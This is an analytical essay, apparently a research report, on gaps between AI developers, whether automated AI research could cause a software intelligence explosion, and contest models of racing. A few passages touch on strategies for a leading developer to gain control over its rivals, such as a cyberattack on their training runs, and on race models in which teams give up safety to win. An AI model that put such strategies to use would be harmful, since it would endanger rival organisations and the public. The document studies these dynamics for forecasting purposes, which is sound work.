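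Another difficulty is that the gap can be measured in two ways. A backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to get to where the leader is now. The two are equal if both developers move at the same steady pace. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* put the backward-looking gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Looking forward, it estimated that Moonshot would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview around the end of December, more than eight months after Anthropic announced that model. The forward-looking gap matters more for the scenario because it concerns when the follower would reach the leader's current level, but it is a forecast that assumes Moonshot's past pace continues.

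Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, briefly seemed to have caught up. In October it scored 55 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Unless Artificial Analysis changed its scale in between, the newer American releases had reopened the gap. The index gives a lot of weight to short coding tasks and work by agents, on which Chinese models do relatively well. On cybersecurity, for which Epoch AI keeps a separate index, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind.

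The latest estimate, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), is that the gap between Chinese and American models could widen to as much as nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on copying from American models. A Chinese developer four to nine months behind might still order equipment in the same year as the Americans, if it could buy any. But if research at the frontier were going ten times as fast, that lag would amount to several years of progress at the ordinary pace.

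### What keeps developers level, and what could separate them

Developers buy from the same few suppliers, and most use Nvidia's chips, so a better chip reaches several developers at about the same time. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers or start new companies, as former OpenAI staff did when they founded Anthropic.

Published research helps every developer, and even an unexplained result shows rivals what is possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 and kept most of the training method secret. A little over four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored 140 on the index, higher than either of OpenAI's first two. Google released a reasoning model the next day, and Anthropic released one in February.

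A follower can also copy from a stronger model by distillation, which means training on its answers or using it to grade a weaker model's answers. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing such copying to Chinese companies. Nobody outside those companies knows how much it helped them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that Chinese scores on one index have risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, but it calls this weak evidence because catching up may be easier than going first.

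Theft could close a gap faster than any of these. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, expects that very powerful systems, or the techniques to build them, might well leak or be stolen if a developer held them back for safety reasons. Speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argued that the labs should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. A thief who obtained a finished model would immediately eliminate the victim's capability lead, but would still need chips to run it. A victim with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many automated researchers.

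Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to catch up. A developer that stops publishing its research gives its rivals less to learn from, and one that withholds its best model prevents them from training on that model's answers. Automation might also slow the spread of knowledge between companies. If a few people direct thousands of AI agents, fewer employees will know how the latest methods work and be able to take that knowledge to a competitor.

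Unequal compute could also separate developers. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The leading American companies are closer together in compute, and forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same capacity at the end of 2026. As long as human researchers are scarce, a developer with fewer chips can partly make up for it by hiring better people. After full automation it could no longer do this, because its research labour would come from its chips.

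Acceleration could have the largest effect, and so far it has brought the leaders together. In August 2025 Anthropic's best public model scored 144 and OpenAI's scored 150. Fifteen months later both companies were at about 174. Anthropic had gained 30 points and OpenAI 24, compared with the roughly 17 points each would have gained on the trend since 2024. Anthropic's faster pace fits METR's finding that its progress roughly doubled. If Anthropic continued to gain 24 points a year and OpenAI 19, Anthropic would be five points ahead after another year, a gap OpenAI could close with one good release. A lead of 35 points would require a much larger difference in pace.

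### One winner or several

Many writers on the subject expect a single winner. In their view, the first developer to automate research improves its AI, the better AI improves itself faster, and a head start of weeks grows until nobody can catch up. *AI 2027* describes a similar scenario, with one leading company and its rivals months behind. The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks it more likely that many AI systems of comparable power will coexist, though he stresses how speculative the question is.

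His argument depends on how long a self-improving system takes to double its capability, compared with how many months behind its nearest rival is. A runaway lead requires the doubling time to be much shorter than the gap. If capability doubles every d months and the leader is T months ahead, the leader is 2^(T/d) times as capable. A three-month lead makes the leader twice as capable if the doubling time is three months, eight times as capable if it is one month, and about eight thousand times as capable if it is one week. The time horizons measured by Kinniment and colleagues double every 3.6 months, which would give a factor of 1.8.

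Millidge doubts that the doubling time will be very short. He estimates that training a new model takes three to six months, so a close race leaves time for only one generation. Returns to research seem to diminish, so each doubling may take more effort than the last. Adding chips and power plants takes months or years, even with more capable AI. If the leader did pull ahead, it would still have to use its advantage to gain control over its rivals before they finished their own acceleration. He thinks a cyberattack on their training runs would be the quickest way, and that winning political power or outbidding everyone for compute would probably take too long. The rivals could also combine against a leader that none of them could match alone.

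The training time is the weakest part of this argument. OpenAI set four records on the index between December 11, 2025 and April 23, 2026, or about one every six weeks. Some of those models probably built on the same pre-training run, so a developer can make substantial gains without a new one. At six weeks per generation, a three-month lead amounts to two generations instead of one or none. Millidge allows that progress could be faster still, because an AI system might learn new skills while it works, without a new training run.

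His point about diminishing returns is harder to assess, because nobody has observed research that wasn't limited by human labour. No developer has held a large lead for long since GPT-4, which so far supports his point. But people did most of the research in those years, and progress was fairly steady. This record is therefore good evidence that several developers could reach full automation within months of each other, but much weaker evidence about how far apart they would be afterwards.

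### When public models are level and internal ones are not

These scores, like METR's time horizons, leave out the unreleased models that developers use in their research. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 and gave access only to selected organisations. The public first got a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, fifteen weeks after the staff.

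*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that Mythos Preview would have scored 161. The best public model on February 24, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156. Public scores that day put OpenAI ahead, but Anthropic was already using a model about five points better, a lead equal to four months of ordinary progress. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 162, on April 23. OpenAI's staff had presumably been using it for some time before that, so the true gap between the two companies was at most about two months and may have been zero. The February version of Mythos may also have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced.

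At the ordinary pace, then, withholding models can make the ranking wrong without hiding a very large lead. At ten times that pace, it could hide almost any lead. In the earlier example, one company automates on January 1 and its rival on April 1. If both release their models fifteen weeks after staff start using them, their newest public models on April 1 would date from mid-December, before either had automated. Those models would be 3.5 points apart, which the public would have little reason to notice, while the internal models would be 35 points apart. The difference would begin to show in mid-April, as a sudden jump in the leader's releases, unless the leader decided to release nothing more.

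A company that had automated AI research would have reasons not to release its best model. Rivals couldn't copy from it, and the chips that would have served customers could run automated researchers instead. But holding the model back for long would be expensive, because the company would lose the revenue that pays for those chips. Outsiders might still see signs of an unreleased model. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in early November a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture in quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Such results show that a developer has a strong unreleased model, but not how much stronger it is than a rival's unreleased model.

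The developers would know little more than the public about how close they are to one another. Each can test its own internal models and everyone's released models, but not its rivals' internal ones. It would therefore have to decide how many chips to order without knowing where it stood. It could believe it was level with its rivals when it was thirty months of progress behind, or fear it was far behind when it was level.

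## Whether automated research can speed up without more chips

How many chips a developer should order depends partly on how much more it could get from the ones it has. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, its research might speed up enormously before any new data centre opened. If the easy software improvements ran out first, or if the developer ran short of computing power for experiments, only more chips would help.

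### The feedback loop

Economists usually model research with two opposing effects. More effort brings faster progress, but each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Let A be the efficiency of a developer's software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much useful work, and let E be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

where c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at lower values they partly duplicate each other's work.

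While people do the research, E grows only as fast as the company can hire. After full automation, software does the research. If doubling A lets a developer run twice as many automated researchers on its chips, E is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort raises efficiency by more than enough to double effort again. If r is below 1, the gain in efficiency is too small to do that, and progress fades.

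Suppose that r is 1.5, that researchers never duplicate each other's work (so λ = 1 and β = 2/3), and that the first doubling takes four months. The growth rate is then proportional to the cube root of A, so each doubling takes about 79% (2^(−1/3)) as long as the one before. After ten doublings, the growth rate is about ten times (2^(10/3)) what it was at the start. The ten doublings take 4 × (1 − 0.79^10) ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 17 months.

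With the same first doubling and no duplication, other values of r give very different results. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | Never | 18 years |
| 1 | Equally long | Never | 40 months |
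| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 33 months | 25 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 17 months | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 13 months | 14 months |

Duplication lengthens these times. If λ is 0.6 instead of 1, a developer with r = 1.5 needs about 28 months to reach ten times the pace. The formula must also break down eventually, because at r = 1.5 it implies infinite efficiency after about 19 months. Physical limits must push r below 1 before then, but nobody knows how much earlier.

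Chan and colleagues made the same kind of calculation using averages from past research (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) and a first doubling of 4.5 months. They found that progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months. Their λ is suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. With the same r and a λ of 1, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast.

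### Estimates of the returns to research

The values of 1.2 and 1.9 in the table are the lowest and highest central estimates in Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. They studied three areas of AI research and measured research labour by the number of people who had published papers in each. For language models, their central estimate is 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, it is 1.26, with a range from 0.73 to 2.09. Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. An earlier estimate for computer chess was 0.83.

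These figures come from years in which researchers had growing computing power, so some of the gains credited to their ideas may have come from the added chips. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves large training runs much more than small ones. If the added chips did contribute, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than the historical record suggests. Correcting for other omissions would raise the estimate. Most studies leave out improvements from post-training, and they treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, although even a very large group of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one.

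The pace of improvement also varies widely between kinds of software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collected estimates of how long it took to halve the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard. It took 16 months in image recognition, about eight in language models and four in Go. Across computing more generally, close to half of algorithm families had hardly improved in decades. Language models are the most relevant case if they remain the basis of AI, but a developer whose automated researchers moved to a quite different kind of AI could not count on the same pace of improvement.

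### How large an explosion might be

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses such estimates to calculate a probability of about 60% that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year with no additional chips, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These are years of overall progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and half to growing compute, so with compute fixed, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements.

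Davidson and Houlden's median value of r is 1.2. They began with 1.4, an estimate from computer vision, and doubled it because better training methods make models smarter as well as cheaper. They then raised it to 4 to allow for post-training. They cut it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever-larger machines for discovering new methods. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 because the easiest improvements would be gone by 2030. Each adjustment is defensible, but several change the value by more than 0.2, the gap between 1.2 and 1. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6.

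Their odds depend less on r than on the sudden abundance of researchers. They assume that automation replaces each researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, and that software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. A sixfold jump would be enough to fit three years of progress into one, even if the pace then held steady. On their assumptions, the probability of at least a sixfold jump is 60%, and the probability of at least a twentyfold jump, enough to fit ten years into one, is 17%. These probabilities are almost the same as their final odds, so the acceleration that defines an intelligence explosion adds little on average.

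Some of that jump may happen before full automation. Davidson and Houlden point out that weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements, leaving fewer for their successors. METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled suggests that this early speedup has begun.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Using a simple r means treating research as one kind of work that a developer can always buy more of. If that were right, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses this example to argue for a model with two kinds of progress. These are capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work a given amount of compute produces on those tasks.

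An explosion needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the developer has a vast supply of automated labour, but progress is held up by the tasks that people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow. Each kind of progress has its own returns, and the lower of the two determines whether research accelerates.

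To estimate the returns on efficiency, Tadepalli compared the growth in AI efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth in staff numbers at leading developers, about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates is 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling in efficiency needed to keep up the pace.

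The returns on capability are much higher, at 3.45. Tadepalli derived this figure from METR's time horizons and the lengths of METR's tasks. If tasks become rarer in a regular way as they get longer, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The estimate of how quickly they become rarer is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Time horizons have also begun doubling in less than the 131 days Tadepalli assumed, but faster gains in capability would not help if efficiency is the bottleneck.

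Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs. In 37%, only efficiency fell short, in 7% only capability did, and in the remaining 7% both did. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it reflects the chosen ranges as well as the evidence. The runs show more reliably that much of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency improves. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

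The data on efficiency are poor. Tadepalli averaged four estimates, three of which imply that AI became between 2.5 and 3.2 times as efficient each year. The fourth implies an improvement of 9% a year, because it excludes gains that appear only in large training runs. Dropping that estimate, while keeping half the weight on the one that measures the cost of running models, would raise the returns on efficiency from 1.07 to about 1.24.

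Tadepalli stresses that the model leaves out experiment compute and uses chips only to run automated researchers. If one counts experiment compute as another fast-growing research input, total inputs grew faster than staff numbers alone, and the returns on efficiency fall to 0.8. The model also never reaches full automation, so it describes the lead-up to the scenario better than what happens afterwards.

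### Data and training time

Research can run short of data as well as chips and people. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Artificial data and problems with checkable solutions can make up for part of the shortage, especially in AI research, where an agent can try a change and measure the result. In biology, feedback may require slow and costly laboratory work.

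Automated researchers may be able to improve training data themselves. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. According to Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples, which requires no expertise in any other field. Cindy Wu objects that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replies that some general measures are available, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. This reply is convincing for pre-training, where prediction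 is the goal, but less so for research taste, which no one has found a way to score.

The length of training runs could also limit the pace, although developers can make substantial gains without a new pre-training run. Chan and colleagues add that more efficient methods could reach a given level of capability with a shorter run, but they found no direct evidence on how much either approach would help.

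Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that such obstacles will add up. The essay accepts that AI will become central to AI development and that large changes will follow, but predicts that friction will weaken each round of self-improvement and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. Anthropic's doubled pace is compatible with this view, since a one-time increase looks the same at first as the start of an acceleration.

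### Whether thought can replace experiments

The most serious dispute is about experiments, because even a vast number of automated researchers would have to share the same chips to test their ideas.

Economists describe such a situation with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If K is experiment compute and L is research labour, research output is

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

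where a is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. Start with K = L = 1, so that output is also 1, and then let labour grow without limit. If σ is 1 or more, output grows without limit too. If σ is below 1, the term in L shrinks to nothing and output can't exceed a^(1/ρ). With equal weights, this ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

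Unlimited labour would raise research output about fivefold if the elasticity is 0.7, and about 500-fold if it is 0.9. A fivefold ceiling would rule out a dramatic explosion, but a developer might take years to approach a 500-fold ceiling. Most attempts to measure the elasticity would not be precise enough to distinguish 0.7 from 0.9.

Epoch AI introduced the figure of 0.7 to the debate, taking it from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives several reasons to expect a higher value in AI research. In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital varies by perhaps a factor of two, while automation would change it by a factor of thousands. These studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. Over longer periods,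 companies find new ways to use whatever is plentiful, and automated researchers might reorganise their work in weeks.

Davidson's most important point is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability, so this input to research can grow without more chips. Sceptics reply that the informative experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs. Many ideas that improve small models do nothing for large ones or make them worse. More efficient software doesn't let developers run more of these large experiments, because they use the same gains to make their largest models more capable.

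Davidson answers that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it did not. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but weaker evidence against a milder version, in which researchers always need some large experiments and have so far made up for the shortage by learning to extrapolate from smaller ones. A developer might also come out ahead by accepting smaller models, if its automated researchers could improve models at a hundredth of the largest scale much faster than at full scale.

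Davidson concludes that the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, research without more chips could become at most about 32 times as fast as it is now. A shortage of compute for experiments would then hardly slow an intelligence explosion at first but could stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone would increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

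### Four laboratories and two answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the only attempt to measure the elasticity from AI companies' own behaviour. Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers during those years. If the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, that would mean the two inputs are good substitutes, while a roughly constant ratio would probably mean the companies needed both.

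When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute as the number of calculations, they found an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could replace compute very easily. When they instead counted how many experiments each company could run at the scale of the largest training runs, they got −0.10. In theory the elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

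The same purchases can produce both results. Suppose a researcher's pay rises tenfold relative to the price of a calculation, and companies respond by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. Measured in calculations, the elasticity is 2. But if the largest training runs have also grown 100-fold, each full-size experiment now costs ten times as much relative to pay. Each researcher still has the same number of these experiments as before, so the elasticity is 0 when compute is measured that way.

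Neither estimate is very reliable. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took this ratio from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that the assumption practically fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance and could make the second estimate badly wrong. Another reason to doubt the ratio is that Denain and Wu found that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research budget in 2024. The error wouldn't matter if the ratio were off by the same factor every year, but nobody outside the companies can check that.

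Their theoretical result is more useful. If the elasticity is below 1, a lasting software explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers would already have set off an explosion without AI. A developer that hits the ceiling therefore slows down rather than continuing at a high constant speed, because it has the same chips and the problems get harder.

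### What researchers expect, and what the present speed-up suggests

People who run these experiments might be a better guide to the limits than a formula from manufacturing. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They considered a company that replaces each employee with 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour, while its compute keeps growing at the usual rate. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. They still thought overall progress might be between 2 and 20 times as fast.

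The researchers expected the gains to come from wasting less compute. Automated researchers could watch every experiment, stop the hopeless ones early and fix subtle errors, such as testing the wrong question. They could also run many more small experiments, for which writing the code often takes longer than running it. The researchers disagreed about how much better the choice of experiments could get. One thought that people already choose well, and that noisy results limit how much anyone can improve. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that better researchers would find more of them. Small experiments can also miss methods that only help larger models. For example, training on human feedback made GPT-3 and GPT-4 much more useful, but it might not have improved GPT-2 at all.

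These answers date from March 2024 and come from a small, unrepresentative sample of five people in the interviewers' own professional circle. The range of answers is also consistent with very different elasticities. In the formula with equal weights, 900 times as much labour raises output about 4.5-fold at an elasticity of 0.7 and 16-fold at 0.9.

Davidson and Houlden mention an argument by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland that approaches abundant labour by imagining the opposite, a laboratory whose researchers are fewer and slower. One version compares three companies that use the same total chip time. A slow company has 800 average researchers, who get an enormous number of chips for one week. A normal company has 4,000 researchers and a year. An automated company has 200,000 researchers, all as good as the best in the world, who get the equivalent of fifty years with far fewer chips. Most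 people would expect the slow company to achieve much less than the normal one, perhaps less than a tenth as much. The step from normal to automated is at least as large, so it should bring at least a tenfold gain, unless today's companies happen to be at the exact point where extra labour stops helping.

Critics have found several weaknesses in this comparison. Today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips, so a company suddenly given 500 million chips for a week would flounder, while one built for those conditions would not. Many research groups working in parallel might make the same discoveries over and over. The constant-elasticity formula also produces an asymmetry that the argument rules out. At an elasticity of 0.7, a thousandfold cut in labour would reduce research output to about 1/220, but a thousandfold increase would raise it only 4.5-fold. Someone can therefore agree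 that losing researchers would be crippling and still believe that compute sets a low ceiling on what adding them could achieve.

Anthropic's recent acceleration is the closest thing to a real test. According to O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, the company's staff informally reported that internal tools made them twelve times as productive, while its overall progress only doubled. O'Shei takes this as a sign that faster engineers reach the limits of hardware sooner. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, draws the opposite lesson from a similar gap. Linch argues that AI assistance gives a company no extra chips or data, so it must have much more than doubled the speed of the research work itself to double overall progress.

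Both readings are possible, because such a gap appears with or without a hard ceiling. Twelve times as much labour would raise output 2.5-fold at an elasticity of 0.7 and 3.5-fold at an elasticity of 1, and duplicated work would lower both figures. The staff may also have overestimated their productivity, as people in such surveys tend to. A developer could provide better evidence by giving comparable research teams different amounts of compute and publishing the results.

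### What an extra chip is worth

Premise 2 of the argument is that automation makes compute more valuable to developers. The constant-elasticity formula shows how much this depends on the dispute about experiments. Before automation, when labour and experiment compute are equal, doubling the experiment chips raises research output by roughly 40% at any of the elasticities below. The last column shows the effect of the same doubling once labour has increased a thousandfold.

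| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Gain from then doubling experiment chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times | 4.5 times | 92% |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 10 times | 73% |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 17 times | 60% |
| 1 | None | 32 times | 41% |
| 2.58 | None | 330 times | 1% |

At 0.7, a developer quickly gets most of what automated labour can give it, and after that its progress is almost proportional to its experiment chips. At 2.58, more experiment chips would hardly help, so the developer would use them to run more automated researchers instead, and doubling the number of researchers would raise output by 98%. Compute therefore remains valuable even if thinking can replace experiments, but developers would divide their chips between the two very differently.

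The answers differ more in how long chips stay valuable. In a software explosion with r = 1.5 and no duplicated work, a developer that starts with twice the chips reaches ten times the pace in about nine months instead of 17, so chips already running would be extremely valuable. By the end, software efficiency would double every twelve days, so twelve days of research would help a developer as much as doubling its stock of chips. A data centre due to open two years later would contribute little to the race, unless automated research also sped up the making of chips and power equipment.

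If r is below 1, or if compute sets a low ceiling, chips keep their value for years. Suppose r is 0.7 and experiments are not a constraint. With a fixed number of chips, software progress fades. If the developer keeps adding chips, efficiency eventually doubles r/(1 − r) times, or about 2.3 times, for each doubling of chips. The developer can then sustain its progress only by buying more hardware, so a long contract for chips and power makes sense.

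Extra chips would help least if thinking could replace experiments and additional researchers mostly repeated each other's work. With λ at 0.4, doubling a developer's chips would speed up its research by only about a third. Even then, the developer would gain more from extra chips than a company whose progress depended on how many people it could hire.

The evidence fits a middle case better than either extreme. The interviewed researchers expected both a large speed-up and a shortage of compute. Both would happen if the elasticity were a little below 1, with the pace of research jumping within months and the need for chips growing afterward. One of the five researchers expected companies to have some of their automated workers earn money to buy more compute.

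## Why level rivals race, and whether they could agree to slow down

Automated research would make compute more valuable to a developer even if it had no rivals. Premise 3 is the further claim that a developer level with a rival will spend more on compute than one with a clear lead. Economists study such situations as contests, in which several parties spend money competing for a prize that only one can win, and the losers don't get their money back.

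### What level rivals spend

In the simplest model, which the economist Gordon Tullock made famous, money works like lottery tickets. A company's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. If it spends x, all the companies together spend X, and the prize is worth V, the company can expect to gain

V × x/X − x

Each company keeps spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by only a dollar. If n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, each spends V × (n − 1)/n², and together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize. Two companies each spend 25% of the prize, for a total of half, while four each spend only about 19%, but their total rises to three quarters.

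If one of two companies makes more progress with each dollar, its chance of winning, p, is above one half. Each company then spends p × (1 − p) times the value of the prize.

| Stronger company's progress per dollar, compared with its rival's | Its chance of winning | Spending by each company (share of prize) | Total spending (share of prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 times | 67% | 0.22 | 0.44 |
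| 4 times | 80% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 8 times | 89% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Companies spend less when one is ahead because extra spending changes the odds most when the contest is close. A company with an even chance of winning raises that chance by 2.4 percentage points if it spends 10% more. A company with an 80% chance raises it by only 1.5 points, and its weaker rival gains about the same. The weaker company cuts back because it will probably lose anyway, and the stronger one can then cut back without much risk.

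Today's leads are too small to matter much in this model. If progress per dollar doubled as fast as METR's time horizons do, a three-month lead would reduce total spending only from 0.50 to 0.46 of the prize. If progress per dollar doubled every month, the same lead would reduce total spending to 0.20 of the prize. Simultaneous automation could therefore start a fierce race that becomes much weaker if the follower falls so far behind that it gives up.

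### What the lottery model leaves out

The model assumes second place is worth nothing, but AI companies do well without having the best AI model. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, although OpenAI had the best public AI model for most of it. If the loser keeps half the value of the prize, the companies compete only for the other half, and two equal rivals spend a quarter of the prize instead of half. Full automation might make second place worth less, for instance if the winner could stay ahead permanently.

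The model also gives the smaller spender a fair chance of winning. If the odds depended on the square of spending, small advantages would count for more, and two equal companies would together spend as much as the prize is worth, gaining nothing on average. That version may describe automated research better if extra chips help a company reach the next speed-up sooner.

Accidents would make companies more careful only if the companies themselves suffered from them, because they would ignore damage to everyone else. If every dollar that either company spent also did a dollar of expected damage to each of them, they would spend half as much as they otherwise would.

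For data centre construction, the most important omission is that companies can't always raise as much money as the prize would justify. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. If the prize were worth $10 trillion, two equal companies would want to spend $5 trillion between them, and a pair in which one was four times as effective would want to spend $3.2 trillion. But if investors would provide only $2 trillion in total, either pair would spend $2 trillion, and being level would not increase spending. Premise 3 therefore holds only if companies could raise more when they wanted to, or if investors would provide more when the race was close.

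### Trading safety for speed

A company can also try to win by taking less care. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in their model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety, so more safety makes it slower. The fastest team wins, and the probability that its AI avoids disaster equals the safety level the team chose. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much it hates to lose.

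Suppose both teams know that one of them is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. The follower gains by doing so if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, that is, when s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2, that limit is 0.8 if e is 0.25, but only 0.2 if the teams think losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1). If the teams are exactly level, safety falls to zero, even if they mind losing only slightly.

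Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Take two teams with e = 1 whose capabilities could each fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of one half. If both know both capabilities, the winner's safety averages one third, because teams that know they are close give up nearly all safety. Frontier developers know little about each other's unreleased systems, which in this model makes the race safer for everyone.

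The result is stark because the model has a single round and safety never helps a team win. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that safety does help in practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "race to the top" in which he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He accepts that commercial competition also creates pressure against safety.

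### Evidence from other industries

In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared British industries from 1973 to 1994, measuring innovation by patents and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They argue that a firm level with its rivals innovates to pull ahead and earn more, while a firm that has fallen behind has less reason to catch up if doing so would only bring it thin profits in a crowded market. The curve was steeper in industries whose firms were close in technology, as this explanation predicts.

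The pattern does not hold everywhere. Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers, and suggested that these firms were less evenly matched than the British ones. Together the two studies moderately support premise 3 as a claim about effort. They are weaker evidence about spending on chips, because patents measure research results, not equipment purchases.

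### A tie compared with a clear lead

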